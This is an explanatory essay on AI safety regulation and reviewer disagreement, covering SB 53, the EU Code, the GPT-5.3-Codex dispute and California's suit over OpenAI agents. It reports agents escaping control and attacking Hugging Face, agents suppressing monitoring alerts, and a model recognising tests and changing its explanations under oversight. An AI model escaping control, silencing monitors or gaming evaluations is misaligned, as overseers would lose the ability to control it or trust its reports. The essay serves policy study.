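### After a developer changes its framework

A developer in California can apply a looser rule as soon as its own decision-makers have adopted it. SB 53 then requires the following steps:

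1. The developer judges whether the change is material. The law does not define the word, so a company that considers a change a mere clarification may conclude that it owes the public nothing.
2. If the change is material, the developer publishes the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety, but it must keep the complete version for five years.
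3. When the developer next releases a new frontier model, it publishes a report by the day of release. The report summarises its assessment of catastrophic risk and the part that outside evaluators played.
4. The developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months.
5. The Attorney General may sue if the developer misses a deadline, misleads the public about catastrophic risk or fails to follow its framework.

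SB 53 sets no standard for how good the justification must be. If a company truthfully wrote that it weakened a safeguard because competitors had none, the Attorney General could not reject the reason as inadequate.

The EU's Code of Practice sets out one way to comply with the AI Act. A developer that has not signed it must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements. After a change, a signatory goes through these steps:

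1. It records in a changelog how and why it changed the framework, with a version number and a date.
2. It gives the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of confirming the update.
3. At least once a year, it assesses whether the framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it, and sends the AI Office the result. It must do this sooner if it has reason to think that either is in serious doubt.
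4. If the change undermines its reasons for accepting the risk of a model already on the market, it updates its report on that model.
5. The AI Office can ask questions, test the model and, if necessary, use the Commission's powers to require changes.

A regulator in Europe sees the whole text within about a week, but the public may see only a summary. In California, the public and the Attorney General read the same redacted version, up to 30 days later. Neither system requires the company to wait for a reply.

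In the invented case, the regulator doubts the model's test results because the research team tested it for only one week. California's Attorney General could not order a second week. If the company's framework named the filter, the company would have to publish its reasons for replacing it with a monitor, but the monitor could already be running by then. The AI Office could ask for the test records or test the model with the specialist software the team left out. It too would probably act only after the replacement, unless the company had told it about the plan in advance.

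Regulators can also learn about a change from the company's staff. SB 53 protects whistleblowers who have reasonable cause to believe that their employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. It covers only staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed the same danger might have to rely on other whistleblower laws.

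### Different definitions of severe risk

A company and a regulator can read the same test results and disagree about whether the law covers the risk at all.

| Text | What counts |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars |
| SB 53 | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident of a listed kind |
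| EU AI Act | No number; significant effects on the EU market, public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society that can spread at scale |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident |

SB 53 lists three kinds of incident. In the first, a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In the second, a model without meaningful human oversight carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. In the third, a model evades the control of its developer or user.

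A chemical attack that killed 60 people with a model's help would pass the threshold for a catastrophe in California's SB 53, but fall far short of severe harm as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines it. If a campaign used a model to mislead millions of voters but killed nobody and damaged no property, it would not count as a catastrophe under SB 53. However, the EU's Code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must assess, along with cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

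In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote to urge California not to duplicate the requirements of similar democratic governments, and pointed out that it had just announced its intention to sign the EU's Code. California still enacted SB 53 the next month, and in May 2026 OpenAI published one document to meet both the law and the Code.

The Frontier Governance Framework takes its four risk categories from the Code and its figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion from SB 53. Its definition of loss of control includes California's list of murder, assault, extortion and theft. It uses "systemic risk" in both legal senses. Its 30-day deadline for explaining changes comes from California's law, and it gives the Irish subsidiary's board an oversight role for the EU.

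The single-incident figures suit an explosion or a cyberattack better than manipulation, which may do its harm through many small effects. OpenAI sets three tiers of risk for each of the other categories but none for manipulation, where it considers its approach exploratory. It argues that monitoring after release addresses much of that risk better than testing beforehand. That is plausible for an influence campaign, which depends on how people use the model, but it leaves a regulator with little to examine before release.

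The document is OpenAI's actual framework under SB 53 but only the public summary of the one OpenAI keeps for the EU. Outsiders cannot tell how much more detail the AI Office receives.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex release

The first public dispute over whether a developer had broken SB 53 began weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026 and rated it High in cybersecurity, its first model to get that rating. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, claimed the release broke OpenAI's own framework.

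The Preparedness Framework called for special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project argued OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. SB 53 requires a company to follow its published framework, so releasing the model without them would have broken the law as well as OpenAI's promise.

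OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified what it meant in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's tests had not shown long-range autonomy, and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this judgement.

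The Midas Project rejected both parts of this defence. It argued that if the clause was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. It also doubted OpenAI could show that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find the clause ambiguous.

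OpenAI's reading is somewhat plausible. A model that can't pursue a plan for long has fewer chances to sabotage its developer, so it may not need the same safeguards as one that can. But OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on substitute tests. A precautionary default would have required the safeguards because of that uncertainty, but OpenAI treated the results of imperfect tests as enough to leave them out.

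Calling the statement a clarification also had a legal advantage. SB 53 would have required OpenAI to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days if it had materially changed its framework, but not if it had only explained what the text already meant.

The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the law, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Nobody has tested OpenAI's reading in court, as far as the public record shows. OpenAI has since designated the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53, and describes the Preparedness Framework as its own approach, which sometimes goes beyond legal requirements. Breaking a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework might therefore no longer violate SB 53, although misleading the public about it still could.

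### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project made a second accusation in September, this time under the new document. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the group's complaint that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself or GPT-6 Astra. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, argued that SB 53 lets companies choose their own rules but requires them to follow them.

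OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It had published assessments of these models under its Preparedness Framework, and said the newer document explains how its practices meet particular legal requirements.

Readers can infer the missing tier for cyber offence, because OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity and its definition of Critical closely matches the third and highest tier. The missing tier for loss of control is harder to infer because, according to the Midas Project, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no matching category. That gap matters more after the attack on Hugging Face.

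The Frontier Governance Framework commits OpenAI to reviewing the tiers when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and to documenting its assessments in a report on each model. It leaves OpenAI some leeway because it does not explicitly promise a published tier for each category and calls most of the tiers for loss of control exploratory. However, SB 53 also requires a developer to provide a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessment when it releases a model. OpenAI would have a stronger answer if it could point to a published assessment of loss of control for these three models, whatever it called the result.

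### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* noted that no court had ruled on his allegations.

California Attorney General Bonta cites two laws in the title of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Both are older and more general than SB 53, which he does not cite there. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance law covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

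The attack on Hugging Face fell outside SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement, according to a Politico report summarised in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's agents were running on experimental models, and the incidents that SB 53 requires developers to report mostly involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already occurred. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack voluntarily.

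Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by promising strict control and constant oversight while deliberately removing protections from experimental models and testing them in a flawed environment. In the complaint's introduction, he also accuses OpenAI of failing to comply with "its own internal policies", which the introduction does not name. If they include the Preparedness Framework or the Frontier Governance Framework, a court may have to decide how far ordinary consumer law enforces promises in a safety framework.

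Much of the argument is about what OpenAI knew. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. Ignoring a sign is much worse than missing it, and the state will need evidence of what staff saw. IBTimes UK reported an allegation that OpenAI's models had accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. This would help Bonta show knowledge only if OpenAI noticed the access at the time.

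Other evidence favours OpenAI on this point. Its chief scientist has said the company underestimated the model. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the attack "very weird and unprecedented" in an interview quoted by CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. But Bonta pointed out that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. It could have expected some kind of attack without being able to predict this one.

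The state also alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a number that comes from OpenAI's own account to the Attorney General. These incidents were not necessarily all cyberattacks, and some may have been minor. Bonta complains that he cannot tell because OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state claims that the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*).

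OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, disputed that the company had been uncooperative. He told the press that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General, strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports. He also complained that the suit singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI company had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

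Other companies have had similar problems. Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts days after OpenAI did, and METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. This could help OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than its competitors. It would help less against the charge of deception, which depends on what OpenAI told the public about its own tests.

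Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total would depend on how the court counted violations, and one defendant would need 400 of them to match a single maximum fine under SB 53. An order to change OpenAI's practices could matter far more than the penalties, because a judge could impose conditions on the company's tests, which regulators have no general power to approve.

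The suit names the OpenAI Foundation as well as the business it controls. Bonta had already helped ensure that the foundation's Safety and Security Committee could halt a release, but the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing.

California has financial reasons to be careful with the AI industry. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cited a report that the state had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money had helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, but a regulator may hesitate to ask a court to stop the work of two companies when its state depends on them for so much investment.

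The suit might also make companies more cautious about what they publish voluntarily, because Bonta's evidence includes OpenAI's October report that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and a later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. Mandatory reporting would reduce that problem, since every developer would have to disclose the same kinds of incident.

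OpenAI had asked for something like this in August. It wanted California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, and to make developers monitor them for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. One expert told Fortune that stricter rules might also help OpenAI by hindering smaller rivals. Whatever OpenAI's motive, the proposal would have covered the kind of attack that SB 53 missed.

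### When a government wants fewer restrictions

Bonta wants OpenAI to be more careful. In a dispute that began in January 2026, the US Department of Defense wanted Anthropic to drop restrictions.

Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's involvement. The Defense Department wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. Its officials argued that existing law and policy already governed surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. Anthropic replied that AI models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that the law had not caught up with how much AI could learn about people from legally collected data.

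At the end of February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with the Defense Department and military contractors. Anthropic sued on 9 March in a federal court in northern California. Later that month the judge, Rita Lin, issued a preliminary order against the measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related measure while it considered a separate challenge. Neither ruling was a final judgment.

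The restrictions were terms of use, separate from the capability thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The dispute is still relevant to safety frameworks because the government used its power as a customer. Anthropic's contract with the department was worth up to $200 million, while the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million. A company deciding whether to keep an unpopular safeguard may fear losing such a customer more than it fears a regulator.

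Anthropic kept its restrictions and lost the department as a customer. In September the department announced that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products" and removed them from the Maven Smart System, a military data platform made by Palantir.

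## Why the three groups can fail to agree

The Defense Department and Anthropic could have agreed on how reliable Claude was and still disagreed about who should set its limits. Disputes about thresholds and safeguards often combine disagreement about facts with disagreement about who should decide. An executive considering another month of tests needs to know how much of the dispute is about facts, because tests cannot settle who should set a limit.

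### Unequal access to evidence

People who have seen different evidence can reach different conclusions without anyone making a mistake. Anthropic removed five passages from the public version of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 but let its Stress-Testing Team, other technical employees and some outside reviewers read them. METR read all five and thought publishing them would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk.

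Anthropic's private answers to METR made more difference. Opus 4.6 refused less often than earlier models to help with AI safety research, and METR first objected that this proved little unless Anthropic examined the cause. METR withdrew the objection after Anthropic explained the cause. Someone who has only the published evidence would still be right to raise it.

Private access can also reveal problems. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for signs that they rewarded power-seeking. It told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them, and that people had then done a basic check of those. METR still had some doubt about the 4%, but on balance the extra information led it to downgrade its objection from significant to minor.

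The company also knows about newer models. A Risk Report may describe the models as they stood up to 30 days before publication, and the August 2026 report covered events up to 15 July. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought this gap would have been fine a year earlier but now seemed long. He could only guess whether one internal model was specialised for the company's own tasks or too dangerous to release.

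A reviewer can partly make up for this by vouching for what readers can't see. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise.

### Different questions

Some apparent disagreements come from people answering different questions. For example, METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk from the mid-July models was low, but METR doubted that the models were still below a threshold. An executive may ask about a model's marginal risk when a regulator asks how dangerous it is in itself. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that one actor's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

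METR grades each claim separately on the information provided, the quality of the reasoning and whether METR agrees. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 could not reason secretly or plan far enough ahead to do ambitious harm under the existing safeguards. METR found significant problems with the reasoning but agreed with the claim. It also found significant problems with Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from its tests, and there it marked itself "uncertain". A newspaper could accurately report "significant issues" in both cases and miss that METR agreed with only the first claim.

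Small changes in wording can matter as much. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die that you know has a star on one side and that might have stars on three others. If someone asks how confident you are that a star will come up, 1/6 is a reasonable answer, but if they ask whether a star could come up, you might say 4/6.

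In the invented case, the research team has counted 11 successful attacks on the monitor, while the external reviewers are thinking about attacks that nobody has tried. Both groups have answered sensibly, but an executive who hears a low number from one and a high number from the other might conclude that someone is careless or alarmist. CSET argues that ignorance is the main kind of uncertainty in AI risk and recommends methods that distinguish "belief" from "plausibility".

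### Different starting beliefs

Two people can agree on the question, see the same test result and still end far apart because they started far apart. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. It says how a person should revise a probability when new evidence arrives:

odds of "unsafe" after the test = odds before the test × (chance of this result if unsafe ÷ chance of this result if safe)

Suppose the company in the invented case runs a new test of the monitor, and the result is five times as likely if the replacement is safe as if it is unsafe. The regulator starts with a 20% belief that the replacement is unsafe, which is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Dividing the odds by five gives 0.05, which is a probability of 0.05 ÷ 1.05, or 4.8%. The table repeats this calculation for the other groups, then adds a second and third test of the same strength.

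| Group | Belief that it is unsafe | After one test | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External reviewers | 50% | 16.7% | 3.8% | 0.8% |
| Regulator | 20% | 4.8% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Research team | 5% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.04% |

All three groups revise their beliefs correctly after the first test and become less worried, but the reviewers are still about 16 times as worried as the research team. Further tests bring all three groups' worry close to zero only if each test gives an unsafe monitor a new chance to fail. Repeating the same 1,000 attacks would add very little evidence.

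Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6 included a starting belief that the model was very unlikely to have dangerous goals, because its training and abilities were so similar to those of Opus 4.5. METR, which had private information about the training, thought the changes might be large enough that the older model's behaviour gave no strong assurance about the new one. METR rated this a minor issue, but a reader who shares Anthropic's belief needs much less evidence from the tests than a reader who shares METR's view.

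### Different burdens of proof

A burden of proof determines how sure people have to be before they act, and what happens if nobody can be that sure. If the rule in the invented case allows the replacement when the chance that it is unsafe is below 5%, the research team and the regulator approve after one test, but the external reviewers don't. Under a 1% limit, even the research team has to refuse, because its estimate is 1.04% before rounding.

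A limit reflects a judgment about how much worse one mistake is than the other. Someone who thinks approving an unsafe replacement is 19 times as bad as rejecting a safe one should set the limit at 5%, and someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad should set it at 1%. Many mistaken refusals hurt the company, through blocked customers and lost sales, but most victims of a biological attack would be people with no connection to the company. A regulator could therefore choose a stricter limit than the company even if the two agreed about the monitor.

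The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was partly about how much OpenAI had to show before leaving out the extra safeguards. Similarly, METR accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's February Risk Report but not the evidence offered for it.

The burden is harder to meet before release. METR's confidence about Opus 4.6 depended partly on weeks of public use, which no developer has when it decides whether to release a model. If the rule demands as much confidence as METR had in March, some models will have to wait for evidence that only their release can provide, unless the company first releases them to a limited group of users.

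### The 2023 experiment on AI forecasts

Starting beliefs about AI can be much further apart than 5% and 50%. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse without recovery) by 2100. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call the method adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what would change their minds.

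Eleven participants were sceptics: nine superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records, and two experts in the field. The other eleven were experts worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and people in the effective altruism movement had referred these eleven. For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried expert 31.

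| Group | Median estimate before | Median estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried experts | 25% | 20% |

The groups' estimates differed by a factor of 250 at the start and about 170 at the end. Even this narrowing was not due entirely to the arguments. Three of the six worried experts who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention policymakers and the public had paid to AI risk since the release of GPT-4.

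Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. Both also expected powerful AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median worried expert 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100. But the sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried experts pointed to the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. The worried experts' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

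The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow a typical gap between a sceptic and a worried expert from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The most informative questions for the worried experts were about progress in alignment research, while those for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

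The study probably overstates disagreement among experts in general, because the institute recruited people who disagreed strongly. The study also concerned the fate of humanity over 77 years, and a question about one model's safeguards should be easier to settle. The sceptics said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them more than theory. The attack on Hugging Face may be such a demonstration, but it came three years after the study ended.

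Scientists who try adversarial collaboration on narrower questions report more changes of belief. In the survey described in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants said someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and about 41% gave answers the researchers classed as complicated.

People with very different beliefs may still support the same decision. One participant in the 2023 study thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. If the limit had been 0.1%, the median sceptic and the median worried expert would both have said no.

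### Conflicting interests

In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun, director of Open Markets Institute Europe, accepted that many of the companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held". He also pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic are spending huge sums while cheaper rivals catch up. Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, found it suspicious that American companies were calling for slower development just as Chinese open-weight models were undercutting their prices, though she thought the companies had safety concerns as well as commercial ones.

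Commercial interests can push a company towards stricter rules for everyone as well as looser rules for itself. Von Thun worried that the large developers would form a "safety cartel" and use safety rules to keep competitors out. The other groups have interests too. Reviewers may want to be invited back, and a state may depend on the industry's investment.

Interests affect which results people publish, and that can change how strong the published evidence is, even though an interest does not make a claim false. Suppose that a safe monitor passes a test 95% of the time and an unsafe one 19% of the time, so a pass is five times as likely if the monitor is safe. If a company runs five such tests independently and publishes only the best result, an unsafe monitor has a 65% chance of passing at least once, and a safe one is almost certain to. The published pass is then only about 1.5 times as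 likely if the monitor is safe. It should lower the regulator's belief that the monitor is unsafe from 20% to about 14%, whereas a pass on a single test would lower it to 4.8%.

A regulator who merely suspects a company of publishing only favorable test results will discount an honest result as well. The company can prevent this by announcing each test before running it and publishing every outcome.

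### Evidence from the systems under review

AI systems now help produce the evidence about AI systems. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran small investigations of whether the model would overlook bad behaviour when monitoring another copy of itself. Anthropic saw nothing concerning, but an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, did most of the grading. Anyone who distrusts Claude's judgment, or shares METR's doubt that such scenarios fool the model, will give these results less weight than Anthropic did.

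OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra show the same difficulty. According to Tom's Hardware, the share of misaligned outcomes in one internal test of computer use fell from 18.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% with Astra. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor. In tests of its ability to evade oversight, the model began to recognise when it was being watched and changed its explanations in response, though OpenAI said it still struggled to hide its reasoning during complex tasks. One reader can take the fall to 3.4% as a real improvement while another asks how much of it came from the model being better at noticing tests, and the percentages alone are not enough to settle the question.

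If an unsafe model recognised half of the tests and behaved as well as a safe model on those, its chance of passing would rise from the earlier 19% to 57%. A safe model would then be only about 1.7 times as likely to pass as the unsafe one.

Repeating the tests may not help. Reviewers may think an unsafe model is equally likely to recognise all tests of this kind, and so pass them, or to recognise none. In that case, even a thousand passes can be at most twice as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. A reviewer who started with a 50% probability that the model was unsafe could not get below 33% from these tests, and would need other evidence, such as records of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

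Anthropic expects this problem to grow. It warns that once AI can automate research, AI systems might do much of the work behind a risk assessment and might also be good at deception and hiding evidence. It recommends that assessments then meet very high standards of evidence and carefully analyze whether AI systems may have manipulated much of the key evidence. The investigators of the attack on Hugging Face have already relied on AI agents for much of their work.

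### Aumann's agreement theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same priors (beliefs before they see any evidence), revise them by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of each other's posteriors (beliefs afterwards) for an event, then those posteriors are equal. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on.

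It does not assume that they share their evidence. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2015), the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson explain that a person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows.

For example, suppose a safeguard has a fault in one of four components, each equally likely, and is unsafe if the fault is in component 1 or 4. A company tester can tell only whether the fault is in the first two components or the last two. An outside reviewer can tell only whether it is in component 4. If the fault is in component 1, the tester narrows it down to 1 or 2 and estimates a one in two chance that the safeguard is unsafe. The reviewer can rule out only component 4 and estimates a one in three chance.

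When the reviewer says "one in three", everyone learns that the fault is not in component 4. If it were in component 3, the tester would now know and say 0%. The tester says 50% again, so the reviewer can rule out component 3 and also moves to 50%. They now agree, although neither has shown the other any evidence.

Real disputes over AI safety fail to meet the theorem's conditions in several ways:

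- **Priors differ.** Anthropic and METR expected different things of Opus 4.6 before looking at its tests, and the groups in the 2023 study started much further apart.
- **Posteriors are not common knowledge.** Anthropic and METR described the risk from Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible", which could stand for 0.1% or 1%. Two people can agree on the phrase and disagree about the number.
- **Trust is missing.** A regulator who thinks that a company has chosen its estimate to win approval cannot treat it as an honest summary of what the company knows.
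- **The event differs.** The theorem concerns one event, but a company and a regulator may mean different harms by "catastrophe".

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* argues similarly against applying Aumann's result to practical disputes. It calls the assumption of identical priors especially problematic and notes that whatever stops people from sharing data can also stop them from making their honest estimates common knowledge.

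The theorem therefore does not show that anyone in these disputes is irrational. It does suggest an easy improvement, in which each group states its probability for the same precisely defined event, then states it again after hearing the others.

### When the votes do not add up

The three groups together may not have a clear and reasonable view, even if each group does. The framework in the invented case allows the replacement only if both conditions hold, and the regulator's doubts count as a rejection here.

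| Group | Model cannot yet do the task | Monitor works as well as the filter | Replace the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research team | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| External reviewers | Yes | No | No |
| Regulator | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each condition wins two votes out of three, so a company that counts votes on the conditions approves the replacement. But two of the three groups oppose the replacement, so a company that counts votes on the replacement itself rejects it. The majority's views are inconsistent even though each group's are consistent, which philosophers call the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars first noticed it in courts, where judges may vote separately on whether a contract existed, whether the defendant broke it and whether the defendant is liable.

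With more conditions, a group can even vote unanimously against a proposal when a majority accepts each condition for it. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives the example of three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each will do so only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Two of the three accept each condition, but each employee rejects a different one, so all three vote against the device.

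List and Pettit proved that changing the voting rule does not solve the problem. They set three requirements for a method of combining judgments:

- It must work for every consistent pattern of individual views (universal domain).
- It must give everyone equal weight (anonymity).
- It must treat every question in the same way (systematicity).

No such method can guarantee that the group has a view on every question, does not contradict itself and accepts what follows from its views.

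In the invented case, two of the three groups think that the model cannot do the task, two think that the monitor is good enough, and two deny that both are true. A method that gives every group equal weight and treats every question alike has to accept all three of these statements or none of them. If it accepts all three, the group contradicts itself. If it accepts none, the group also contradicts itself, because it must take a view on each question. Rejecting the third statement commits it to holding that both conditions are true, yet it has accepted neither.

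A group can escape by giving something up, and List and Pettit consider four ways workable:

- **Convergence.** If discussion brings the views close enough together, majority voting works again. One change of mind would be enough here. If a longer test satisfied the regulator, the conditions would win three votes and two, and the replacement would win two.
- **Authority.** One person decides, perhaps subject to appeal. Anthropic and OpenAI both rely largely on this, since their executives decide most cases.
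- **Priority.** The group votes on some questions and derives the rest. A framework that lists conditions for a release invites people to vote on the conditions. But a reviewer who is sure that the replacement is dangerous may reason backwards and conclude that one of the conditions must be false.
- **Special majorities.** The group accepts a statement only with unusually strong support. With three questions, List and Pettit show that support from more than two-thirds prevents contradictions. Here that means all three groups, and they are unanimous on nothing, so the group has no view at all. The filter would stay only if the rules made that the default.

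The group could also live with the contradiction or ignore what follows from its own views, but both are poor options. Consistency alone does not make any of the workable methods more likely to be right.

### What more evidence can settle

More evidence affects each cause differently.

| Cause | What more evidence can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal access | Remove the disagreement, if everyone sees it | Overcome a good reason for secrecy |
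| Different questions | Help once the groups agree on the question | Choose the question |
| Different starting beliefs | Narrow the gap, if the tests are independent | Close a very large gap quickly |
| Different burdens of proof | Satisfy even the strictest limit | Determine what the limit should be |
| Conflicting interests | Persuade doubters, if the company can't select the results | Remove the interests |
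| Evidence from AI systems | Help if the systems cannot recognise or influence the tests | Help by repeating tests that they can recognise |

In the invented case, a second week of testing with the specialist software could resolve the regulator's doubt. The external reviewers' objection also looks factual, and the company could test it by hiring attackers to study the monitor and try to beat it. But if they succeed while the monitor still stops as many ordinary attacks as the filter, the research team and the reviewers could both cite the result as support, and someone would still have to decide what "as well as the filter" means.

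## Ways to decide when reviewers remain split

If further discussion changes nobody's mind in the invented case, the outcome depends on the company's rule for settling a split. The table applies seven such rules to the case and counts the regulator's doubts as a rejection.

| Rule | Result in the invented case | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides after hearing advice | The chief executive may go either way | The chief executive, and the staff who write the briefing |
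| Majority vote | Two to one against the replacement | The reviewer with the middle view, and whoever words the question |
| Unanimity, so any reviewer may veto | The filter stays | The most cautious reviewer |
| Approval by two separate offices | The monitor replaces the filter only if both agree | The less willing office |
| Precautionary default | The filter stays while it is uncertain whether the model can do the task | Whoever judges that the uncertainty is over |
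| Limited or conditional approval | The monitor replaces the filter for some users, such as vetted medical schools | Whoever sets the conditions and decides who meets them |
| Delay until named evidence arrives | The filter stays until attackers who have studied the monitor have tried to beat it | Whoever names the evidence and judges whether it is enough |

Requiring approval from two offices adds protection only if the offices are independent. If the chief executive can dismiss the head of the other office, the chief executive effectively decides alone. Limited approval tends to favour the people who made the proposal, because withdrawing the monitor once medical schools rely on it is harder than refusing it at the start. But limited use also produces evidence that tests before release cannot.

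A delay needs a date as well as a list of evidence. Without one, it can become a refusal that nobody has to defend.

A veto also preserves whatever is already in place, safe or not. If the company had proposed adding a safeguard, a unanimity rule would have let a single reviewer block it. A company that wants vetoes to make it more careful therefore has to limit them to proposals that loosen protections.

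### Error rates for three reviewers

The rules differ in how often they lead to the wrong decision. As an illustration, suppose each of three reviewers wrongly rejects a safe change 10% of the time and wrongly accepts a dangerous one 30% of the time, and that they make their mistakes independently.

A majority is wrong when exactly two reviewers are wrong or all three are. If p is the chance that one reviewer is wrong:

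chance that the majority is wrong = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

If three reviewers each have an independent probability p of being wrong, the probability that a majority is wrong is 3p²(1 − p) + p³. The first term is multiplied by 3 because there are three possible pairs of reviewers who could be wrong. For a safe change, p is 0.1, so the probability is 0.027 + 0.001, or 2.8%. For a dangerous change, p is 0.3, so the probability is 0.189 + 0.027, or 21.6%.

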